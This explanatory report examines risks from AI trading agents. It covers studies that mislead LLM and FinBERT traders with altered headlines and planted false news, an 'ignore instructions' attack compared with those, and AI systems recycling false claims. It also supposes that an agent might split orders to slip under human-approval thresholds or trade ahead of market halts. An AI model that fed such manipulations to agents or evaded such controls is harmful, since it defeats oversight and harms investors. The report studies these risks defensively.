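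The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader would not notice, and ran the whole 14 months again. They did this for every share and every day with news. One kind of alteration stopped the model from recognising which company the headline was about. The other reversed the headline's apparent tone. The researchers tested ten models, and both kinds misled all ten at least some of the time, but to very different degrees. These are the results for the alteration that hid the company's identity:

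| Model | Gain without interference | Average change, up or down | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 2.2 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 3.8 points | 15.0 points |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 points | 16.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 points | 17.7 points |

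FinLLaMA and FinBERT, two models built for finance, earned the most on unaltered news and were among the easiest to mislead. A firm that chose its model by past returns would have picked one of them. The researchers wrote a simple filter that undid this alteration completely, though they warn that an attacker could use variants it would miss.

The loss of 17.7 percentage points is the worst of several thousand runs, and it came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Altering headlines about Nvidia the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. One changed trade affects how much cash the system has for all later trades, so a small disturbance can change the rest of the simulation.

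With FinBERT, hiding the company's identity lowered the return by 3.7 points on average, about a third of everything the news had added over 14 months. Even this average looks too large to be explained by the lost information, because the researchers had tampered with only one share on one day. The undisturbed run may have been lucky, so that almost any disturbance would have lowered the return. The study is much better evidence that headlines can mislead these models than of how much money a firm would lose.

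In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested false stories that a person could also read. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o mini and decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US shares. The hypothetical attacker could only post in public. Adding a false story changed the agent's action or the number of shares it traded in 62% of cases on average. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions, a more familiar attack on LLMs, worked in 14%.

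Whether a story looked like news mattered most. Some stories that always changed the decision had no effect once the researchers removed signs of credibility, such as a named source, but kept the claim the same. More capable models were not much safer. GPT-4o resisted some of the subtler manipulations, but invented facts still changed its decisions 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Manipulation still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated, but only 9% of the time when they had a central decision-maker.

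This result is partly unavoidable, because a trading agent is supposed to sell when it reads that a chief executive has been arrested, and this one had no way to check the report. The study also had no human traders for comparison, so it cannot show that machines are more easily misled than people, who believed many false reports in April 2025. Rizvani and colleagues' alterations more clearly show a weakness that only machines have, because a person would still read the original headline.

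Neither study let the agents' trades move the price, so neither tested the whole loop. But in a monoculture, many agents could make the same mistaken trade at once, causing a larger initial price move that others could take as confirmation.

### When AI systems read each other's writing

The text loop can run without involving prices. An AI system writes something false, a website publishes it, and a second system uses it in another article or in investment advice. A third system then finds two sources that agree, although both trace back to the same false claim.

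Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has lost its largest customer, and that a report of the loss is three times as likely to appear if the loss happened as if it didn't. One report raises the chance to 25%. Five independent reports would raise it to 96%. But if the other four are rewrites of the first, the chance is still 25%. An agent that counts articles without tracing their origin will be almost certain of something that is probably false. The loop breaks if a publisher checks the claim before printing it, or if the agent looks for the original source.

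Automated systems were recycling news by mistake long before LLMs. In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy appeared in a list of popular stories on a newspaper's website, apparently because a single reader had opened it at a quiet hour. Google's software found no date on the article and listed it as new. It reached traders when an employee of an investment newsletter came across it and sent a summary to Bloomberg terminals. United's shares lost about three-quarters of their value before the exchange halted trading, and they closed about 11% down.

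LLMs have made some of the steps easier. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* describes a reporter who claimed in a blog post to be the world's best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Within 24 hours, leading AI systems were repeating the claim as fact. The test was easy because the subject was obscure and had no competing sources, but many small companies are in the same position. Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment in which other researchers added LLM-written articles to a news collection. AI forecasters that searched the collection changed their predictions.

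Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an error in one AI system's text passed through other systems and moved a market price. Such a case would be hard to document because firms rarely disclose what their agents have read. In the October 2026 trading experiment, agents repeated one another's phrases and rules, but they were reading a shared message board, not the open web.

Machine-written news can also help a market. In 2014, the AP began publishing automated reports on company earnings, including many about companies that journalists had ignored. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found in 2018 that trading volume and liquidity in those companies' shares rose as a result. The software filled templates with figures from a reliable source, so it had little opportunity to produce false information, but an LLM that writes about whatever it finds online has much more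 opportunity to do so.

### Rumours that can come true

A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, whereas a false tweet about explosions at the White House does not cause explosions. Denying the rumour may do little good because, as in the ECB's game, withdrawals hurt everyone who stays. A depositor who knows the rumour is false may still leave if she expects others to believe it.

Silicon Valley Bank had large losses on its bonds, so the run on it in March 2023 did not start from a false rumour. But its customers discussed the run heavily on Twitter. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied how other US regional banks fared at the time, using about 5.4 million tweets (Fortune, 2023). In the 2025 revision, banks that Twitter users had already discussed a lot before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value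 than other banks. The estimate in the June 2023 draft was 6.6 points, for the third of banks with the most Twitter exposure.

The amount of attention made the run worse, but the negative tone of the tweets did not. This suggests that depositors and investors were reacting to how many people were watching the bank. If so, even many posts saying a bank is safe could do harm.

Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, found a similar pattern from 2009 to 2022, before the run. They studied non-core deposits, which are mostly large fixed-term deposits and money placed through brokers. If a little-discussed bank loses $100 of these deposits when its profits fall, a bank in the middle third for Twitter attention would lose $141 after the same fall, and one in the top third would lose $174. Banks that attract attention may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.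 But when Twitter doubled the maximum length of posts in 2017, banks that had received little attention got more of it, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to profits. Attention had no such effect on core deposits, which include most ordinary people's current and savings accounts.

That last result is a reason to doubt some alarming figures from a study by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. The firms showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 UK residents. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. From these answers, the firms projected that £10 of targeted advertising could lead people to withdraw up to £1 million.

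People who tell a pollster they would move their savings may not do it, because moving money takes more effort than answering a question, and insurance protected most of the respondents' deposits anyway. The study also projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money, although perhaps one person in a hundred clicks on a typical online advert. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) lists the study as a hazard rather than an incident because no run took place. The danger is more realistic for companies with millions in uninsured deposits, like many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers. AI agents that managed those companies' cash could remove much of the effort that now slows a withdrawal, but so far LLM depositors have run on banks only in simulations such as *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026).

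### Models trained on their own output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the training loop in *Nature* in 2024 and called the resulting degradation model collapse. They trained a language model on human writing, a second on text from the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare events tend to disappear first. Suppose shares crash on one day in 100, and a model learns from a sample of 100 days. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no crash. In that case the model will assign crashes zero probability, and the data it generates won't contain any. If every later model learns from 100 days that the previous one produced, crashes cannot return once they have vanished, and the chance that they have vanished is 53% after two generations and nearly 75% after five.

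This process depends on throwing the original data away. If the first 100 days include one crash, and developers keep them while adding 100 machine-made days per generation, at least one day in 1,000 is still a crash after nine generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed this more generally. In a simple statistical model, the error due to noise after n generations is n times its original size if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by

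1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

Later work has qualified both sides. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data, because the machine-made part keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data would prevent collapse if developers kept none of the original data. Each generation adds a random error that shrinks as its sample grows, so the total error stays bounded only if the samples grow fast enough. Doubling the sample every generation would work, but increasing it by a fixed number of examples each time would not.

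Nobody has shown that model collapse has affected a market. Financial firms are better placed than most to avoid it, because they hold decades of prices and company accounts from before LLMs existed, and companies keep publishing new results. The risk is greatest where real data are scarce. Some firms train models on simulated crises because there have been few real ones, and crises are the kind of rare event that would disappear from the data if each model were trained on the previous one's output.

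A slower version of the training loop could occur even if firms used only genuine market data. Prices record what traders did, but if AI agents do much of the trading, the next generation of agents will learn from a market that the previous one shaped. If agents kept prices calm for ten years, as some of the experiments suggest they might, their successors could learn that large falls hardly ever happen and borrow too much. People have made the same mistake after long calm periods. Much as with model collapse, the remedy is to keep data from the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020 in the training set.

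## Can a human in the loop prevent the damage?

Several people at CNBC could have stopped the false tariff story in April 2025, and none did, so putting a person into a process does not guarantee that mistakes will be caught. Even so, the usual proposal for AI traders is a human in the loop, who must approve every order or at least every large one. Trading firms also have other controls, several of which act much faster than a person can.

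### Six safeguards inside a firm

Suppose a fund wants an AI agent to trade European shares. Before it goes live, staff test it on past prices and invented crises. They also set limits, which software checks before any order leaves the firm. The agent might be barred from placing an order above £2 million or more than 5% away from the latest price, and from adding to its positions once it has lost £500,000 in a day. Orders above a lower threshold, say £1 million, need a trader's approval. While the agent trades, staff watch its positions and can stop it with a kill switch in an emergency. A named manager is accountable for these safeguards, so at least one person has a strong reason to check that they work.

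| Safeguard | When it acts | Does it need human judgement at the moment of trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before use and after significant changes | No |
| Limits on size, price and loss | Before each order leaves the firm | No, people set them in advance |
| Approval above a threshold | Before each large order | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Seconds to hours after a trade | Usually, though software can raise the alarm |
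| Kill switch | When a person or a program triggers it | Only if a person has to press it |
| Named responsible person | Before trading starts and after problems | No |

A kill switch stops a firm's trading but leaves it with the positions it already holds, which can go on losing money. If the firm is a market maker, switching off also removes liquidity from the market, as it did when many firms switched off on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

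### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code for it. The code ran on Knight's order router, which splits customers' orders into pieces and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

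Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

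Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers already had their shares. Senior staff saw a large position growing in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high.

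Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, presumably because they suspected it was the cause. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion short in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also traded at prices that the software fault had distorted. Knight merged with another trading firm the following July.

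### Which control would have stopped it?

Having a person approve each of the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the orders. The mistake arose later, in what the router did with them. Approving the router's own trades was impossible, since 4 million approvals at five seconds each would take one person about 230 days of nonstop work.

The SEC named several simple measures that could have prevented the loss: a second technician to check the installation, a procedure for acting on the error messages, and a test of Power Peg in 2005. People would have done most of this work, before the market opened and with time to think.

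If all of that had failed, an automatic limit could still have kept the loss small. The account that held the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit in roughly one second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, a $100 million limit would have reduced the loss from $460 million to about $7 million.

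The technology was not exotic. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

Staff eventually stopped the router, but they spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers who are allowed to disconnect a system before investigating can act within a minute or two. If they have to understand the fault first, they may take much longer and may make it worse.

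### What trading rules require

The US already had a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers must keep these checks under their direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, but the rule does not require a person to approve orders.

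Knight's chief executive had signed his certificate less than five months before the accident. Because of a drafting error that he did not notice, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. This suggests that naming a responsible person is of limited use if he signs whatever his staff give him. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule still applies. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the proposed changes to this one as conforming amendments.

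EU law is more detailed. MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, and RTS 6, a technical regulation, require firms to test their algorithms, check each order against limits before sending it, monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) tells national regulators how to interpret these rules. It is not binding, but it settles some questions that matter for AI agents.

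ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program has set an order's price, timing or size, even if a trader authorises each order. A program that only suggests an investment to a trader falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. Fifty analysts who act on the same LLM's advice could therefore remain outside the rules on algorithmic trading.

A firm must retest an algorithm after a significant change, and ESMA gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A fund whose agent runs on another company's LLM therefore needs its own way to stop the agent.

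ESMA expects firms to catch loops by checking the running total of an order's pieces against the size of the original order, a check that would have stopped Power Peg.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and a pop-up

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of limit. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order. The trader cannot override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, until risk and compliance staff have reviewed the limit. Hard blocks are compulsory and soft blocks are strongly recommended.

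A trading error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 shows why the distinction between dismissible warnings and hard blocks matters. A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but he entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and he could dismiss it without scrolling down. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion in pieces before the trader cancelled. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, and the episode led ESMA to review how European firms set their limits.

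At Citigroup, the human in the loop was the trader who made the mistake and then approved it. Automatic limits stopped part of the basket, but the bank had none that would have rejected all of it. The trader prevented a far worse outcome by later cancelling the order, when over 99% of what had reached the algorithm was still unsold.

Approval thresholds have a related weakness. If orders above £1 million need approval, an agent can split a £1.5 million order into two of £750,000. ESMA tells firms to stop traders from splitting orders to get round a hard block. A reinforcement-learning program might learn to split orders without any intention to evade, because small orders went through sooner and earned more. No one seems to have documented this in a real market. A firm could guard against it by applying the threshold to the day's total.

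### Does the EU AI Act require a human?

People in this debate often cite the EU AI Act's general duty of human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification.

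The article doesn't currently cover trading systems. It applies only to high-risk systems, and ESMA confirms that the Act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the nearest entries, which are credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance.

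The oversight duty isn't yet in force for those uses either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. The Act may therefore soon require a European bank to have more human oversight of an AI system that scores a £5,000 loan than of one that trades £5 billion of shares. This difference makes some sense because the Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and rights, while MiFID II deals with orderly markets.

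If the EU did add trading to the list, the article's requirement that a stop button bring the system to a halt in a "safe state" would be hard to interpret. A safe state is easy to define for a lift, but a trading system is not safe if it stops while holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares or halfway through a hedge.

### How well do people check machines?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When it failed to alert them, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer.

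Experts are also susceptible to wrong suggestions from AI. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the right category in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Rare mistakes are harder to spot than common ones, even without a machine's advice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The supervisor of a good trading agent is also looking for rare mistakes, because nearly everything the agent proposes is sensible.

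Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose p is the chance that an order is a serious mistake costing L, and a good order earns G. A reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes and wrongly rejects a share f of the good orders. The average gain from review is

p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × G

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 orders. Ten are mistakes that would each lose £50,000, and the rest would each earn £1,000. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes and rejects 5% of the good orders prevents £200,000 in losses and gives up £49,500 in profit. If a better agent makes only one mistake in 1,000 orders, the same reviewer prevents £20,000 in losses on average and gives up about £50,000 in profit. Reviewing every order then loses money, even before counting the reviewer's salary. It could still be worth reviewing the orders that might ruin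 the firm.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. Few of the experiments involved trading, and they measured average performance, while a safeguard is mainly meant to prevent rare disasters. Still, they give little support to the assumption that adding a person necessarily improves a decision.

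The approver may not be independent of the agent, either. If a trader checks an agent's proposal by reading the agent's own summary, or by asking another LLM that makes the same errors, the approval adds little information about whether the proposal is sound.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight. Most assumed that people could recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them. Green concluded from evidence like that above that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

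Green also argued that human oversight policies do harm by making people feel safe. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that its form of oversight works before the public could review the decision.

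Green wrote about decisions such as bail and welfare benefits, where people often dispute the right answer and the harm may never show up in any accounts. Oversight should be easier to improve in trading, because a firm learns quickly that it has lost money and has a strong interest in finding out why. His demand for evidence also fits trading fairly well, because a firm can insert known mistakes among an agent's proposals and count how many its traders catch.

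In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the lawyers Laux and Ruschemeier object more narrowly that the EU's Act focuses on the companies that develop AI, when automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use it. A developer can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but it can't control how many orders a bank gives one trader to approve in a morning.

### When managers push the algorithm

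Human judgement can also make an automated strategy more dangerous. The property company Zillow began buying homes in 2018, using an algorithm to forecast their resale prices. It planned to repair each home and resell it within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, up from about 3,800 the quarter before, and sold only 3,032. In November it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, closed the home-buying business and announced it would cut a quarter of its staff.

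The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow raised its offers for homes above the figures that its algorithm and analysts had chosen. It said managors feared falling behind a rival, Opendoor, and had started a push to buy more homes under the name "Project Ketchup". People often blame the algorithm for the loss, and Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, encouraged that view when he said that home prices had proved much less predictable than the company expected. The higher offers and bad forecasts probably both contributed, but the Journal's account, which relies on people who worked at Zillow, doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

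Sellers would have made either problem worse. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so its forecasts are right on average. Owners who know their homes might accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones. The company then overpays by an average of $10,000 on the homes it buys. If managers add $5,000 to every offer, the company overpays by more and buys more homes.

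Opendoor avoided a similar write-down that autumn but lost over $1 billion in 2022 when the housing market turned. Zillow's decision to stop may therefore have been the best use of human judgement in the affair. That decision took weeks or months and was about strategy, not the price of a particular house.

Danielle Li and colleagues found more systematic evidence about overrides in a 2018 study of hiring. Fifteen companies gave managers the results of a test that predicted how long applicants would stay in a job. Managers who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. Some managers may have had good reasons that the data didn't capture, but on average the exceptions seem to have been mistakes.

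### In a crash of minutes

In the worst phase of the 2010 flash crash, the E-mini fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds. In that time, a person could notice that something was wrong and perhaps halt trading, but could not judge whether a particular order was sensible. Requiring a person to approve each order would mostly slow down trading.

Slower selling can be useful, as it was in Kohli's simulation, but requiring approval also slows buying. When Procter & Gamble's shares collapsed that day, an agent that had to wait for a manager would have missed the chance to buy them, leaving the market without its bid. The managers might also have refused, since many firms no longer trusted their data.

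People could have made a difference before the crash began. The mutual fund company chose a program that ignored the price. Someone could have taken a minute that morning to tell it to pause if the price fell 2%, and then nobody would have had to make that decision at 2:45. People are too slow to approve each order, but they can set limits in advance on what the program does.

An automatic limit that stops an agent from buying more is fairly harmless to others, but one that makes it sell after a loss can feed the kind of spiral that Kohli simulated.

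### In a bubble of months

People have plenty of time to intervene in a bubble, but most of a firm's automatic controls will never detect one. A 5% limit on how far an order can be from the latest price won't stop an agent from buying a share that rises by 1% every trading day, even though the share costs 12 times as much after 250 days. Loss limits don't help while the agent is making money. Kill switches are meant for systems that malfunction, and an agent in a bubble may be doing exactly what its owners asked.

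Somebody therefore has to question the strategy. People are well suited to this slow work. They can ask what profits a company would need to justify its share price, or how much the fund would lose if the price fell back to last year's level. They don't need to forecast better than the agent. They can cap how much the fund puts into one kind of asset and refuse to treat the asset's past gains as a reason to raise the cap.

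In December 2006, Goldman Sachs's mortgage business had lost small amounts of money on about ten trading days in a row, but no single trade had triggered an alarm. The chief financial officer, David Viniar, called traders and risk managers into a meeting, and they decided to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages.

Other banks also had experienced people who could see the same prices. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said of the boom in lending for company buyouts that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance", though he knew the boom might end. Human judgement failed under the same pressure that made GPT-5 Mini give up on fundamental value. In the laboratory, human traders formed bubbles at least as readily as most of the LLMs.

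The difference between the banks may lie partly in who had the power to say no. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that US banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the crisis took less extreme risk and had fewer bad loans when it came. Cautious banks may have been more willing to set up such departments, so the departments themselves may not have caused the better results. Still, this finding is more encouraging than the evidence on approving individual decisions. An AI agent's supervisor should probably have the same independence, and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's profits.

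Even then, the supervisor controls only one firm's orders. Goldman protected itself by pulling back from mortgages, but other banks kept packaging and buying them well into 2007.

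## What safeguards would work across a whole market?

Goldman Sachs could cut its own exposure to mortgages in 2006, but it had no power over other banks and could not see everything they held. Exchanges and central banks can act on many firms at once, and they can demand information that competitors would not share with each other.

### Why safe firms can be unsafe together

Suppose 20 funds each own £1 billion of the same bond, and each tests whether it could raise £100 million in a day. One fund selling that much would lower the price by 1%, so all 20 pass. If a shock makes them all sell that much on the same day, and their effects on the price add up, the price falls by 20%. Each fund's test is accurate only if the others aren't selling.

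Something similar happened to UK pension funds in September 2022. Many had borrowed, through specialised funds, to hold extra government bonds, and they kept only enough spare collateral for ordinary price moves. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts and bond prices fell. Lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold bonds to raise it, and prices fell further. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks. Its Financial Policy Committee later recommended that the funds hold enough collateral to survive a rise of 2.5 percentage points in bond yields, a larger buffer than any single fund would have chosen by looking only at its own position.

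The committee now applies this reasoning to AI. According to Business Quarter, the committee warned in its November assessment that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its owner intended.

An authority can look for such problems by asking firms across the market the same question. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe shock. It worked out how their combined responses would affect markets, told the firms, and asked again. Some funds had been counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which neither side could have discovered from its own accounts.

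Supervisors know much less about who uses which AI model. Transaction reports in the EU identify the person or algorithm behind an investment decision, but each firm makes up its own codes for its algorithms. Two funds whose agents run on the same LLM would therefore appear under unrelated codes.

### How circuit breakers work

An exchange can also stop everybody at the same moment, which avoids the uneven withdrawal that made the 2010 flash crash worse. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The version in force on 6 May 2010 required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even that was not enough, so it did nothing during the flash crash. The current version, which dates from 2013, compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day:

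| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 5,580, again at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800.

Regulators introduced price bands for individual shares after the 2010 flash crash, when some shares sold for a penny. The bands would have prevented those sales. For a large company's shares, they are normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, no exchange may complete a trade below $95 or above $105. If the best offer to sell drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. The bands are 10% for most smaller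 companies, and wider for very cheap shares.

Because the bands follow the price, they don't stop a steady slide. A share that loses 3% every five minutes never reaches its lower band, but it is down 31% after an hour. The market-wide breaker responds only to falls, so trading continued all day when the S&P 500 rose by 9.5% on 9 April 2025. Neither mechanism would interrupt a bubble that grew over several months.

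### March 2020 and January 2016

The current US breaker was first used in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt in New York | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | At the opening | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts did not end the decline, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. But investors had good reason to sell that month, and a halt can only give them time to think. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The group had an interest in that conclusion because some of its members ran the system.

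China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index fell by 7%. On the first day, the index was down 5% by the early afternoon, and it reached the 7% limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% within two minutes of restarting. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, and its spokesman said that some investors had hurried to trade as the index neared the threshold.

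The thresholds were badly chosen. Chinese shares had moved by 5% on many days in 2015, so the first halt was bound to happen often, and anyone who still wanted to sell afterwards had only two percentage points left before the market closed. The US rule leaves six points between its first two thresholds, and reaching the second causes only another short halt. China also had bad economic news and a falling currency that week, so prices would probably have dropped without a breaker, though perhaps more slowly.

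### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained in 1994 how a circuit breaker could bring about a trading halt by making traders rush to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6%, and a fund wants to sell £100 million of shares. It would save £200,000 by selling half now and half in 30 minutes, but if a halt comes in between, it expects to lose £1 million on the half it still holds. It should therefore sell everything now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 20%. The chance might be 10% if every fund splits its sale and 40% if they all sell everything now, so either expectation would prove correct if all the funds shared it.

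Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 model of the whole market. Investors who have borrowed cannot reduce their positions during a halt, so they reduce them beforehand. This lowers the price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

The evidence for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade as a halt or price limit approaches, is mixed. On 27 October 1997, the only day on which an older US circuit breaker stopped the market, the Dow reached the second threshold less than half an hour after the first halt. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found in 2004 that traders had sped up as the halt approached. In Taiwan, where a share could move by at most 7% a day, a 2003 study found strong acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak acceleration towards the lower one. The 2021 working group saw little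 sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. But that was a poor test, because on three of the four days with halts the market had been open for five minutes or less, so traders had hardly any time to rush.

In a 2019 study of trading pauses in single shares on the NASDAQ exchange, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped traders find a better price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

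No published study seems to have tested whether AI agents rush to trade before a halt. An LLM can look up the thresholds, and a reinforcement-learning program might learn from experience that selling after a 6% fall is better than being unable to sell when trading halts at 7%. AI agents may therefore produce a stronger magnet effect than people do. An exchange could make the threshold random, much as the London Stock Exchange ends its auctions at a random moment to deter manipulation. Agents would then not know the exact threshold, but they might start reacting to the risk of a halt much earlier.

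### The Bank of England's position in 2026

The UK has no market-wide circuit breaker like the American one. The London Stock Exchange instead pauses individual shares and holds a short auction. The Bank of England has begun to discuss stopping a whole market because of AI, which would be new for the country.

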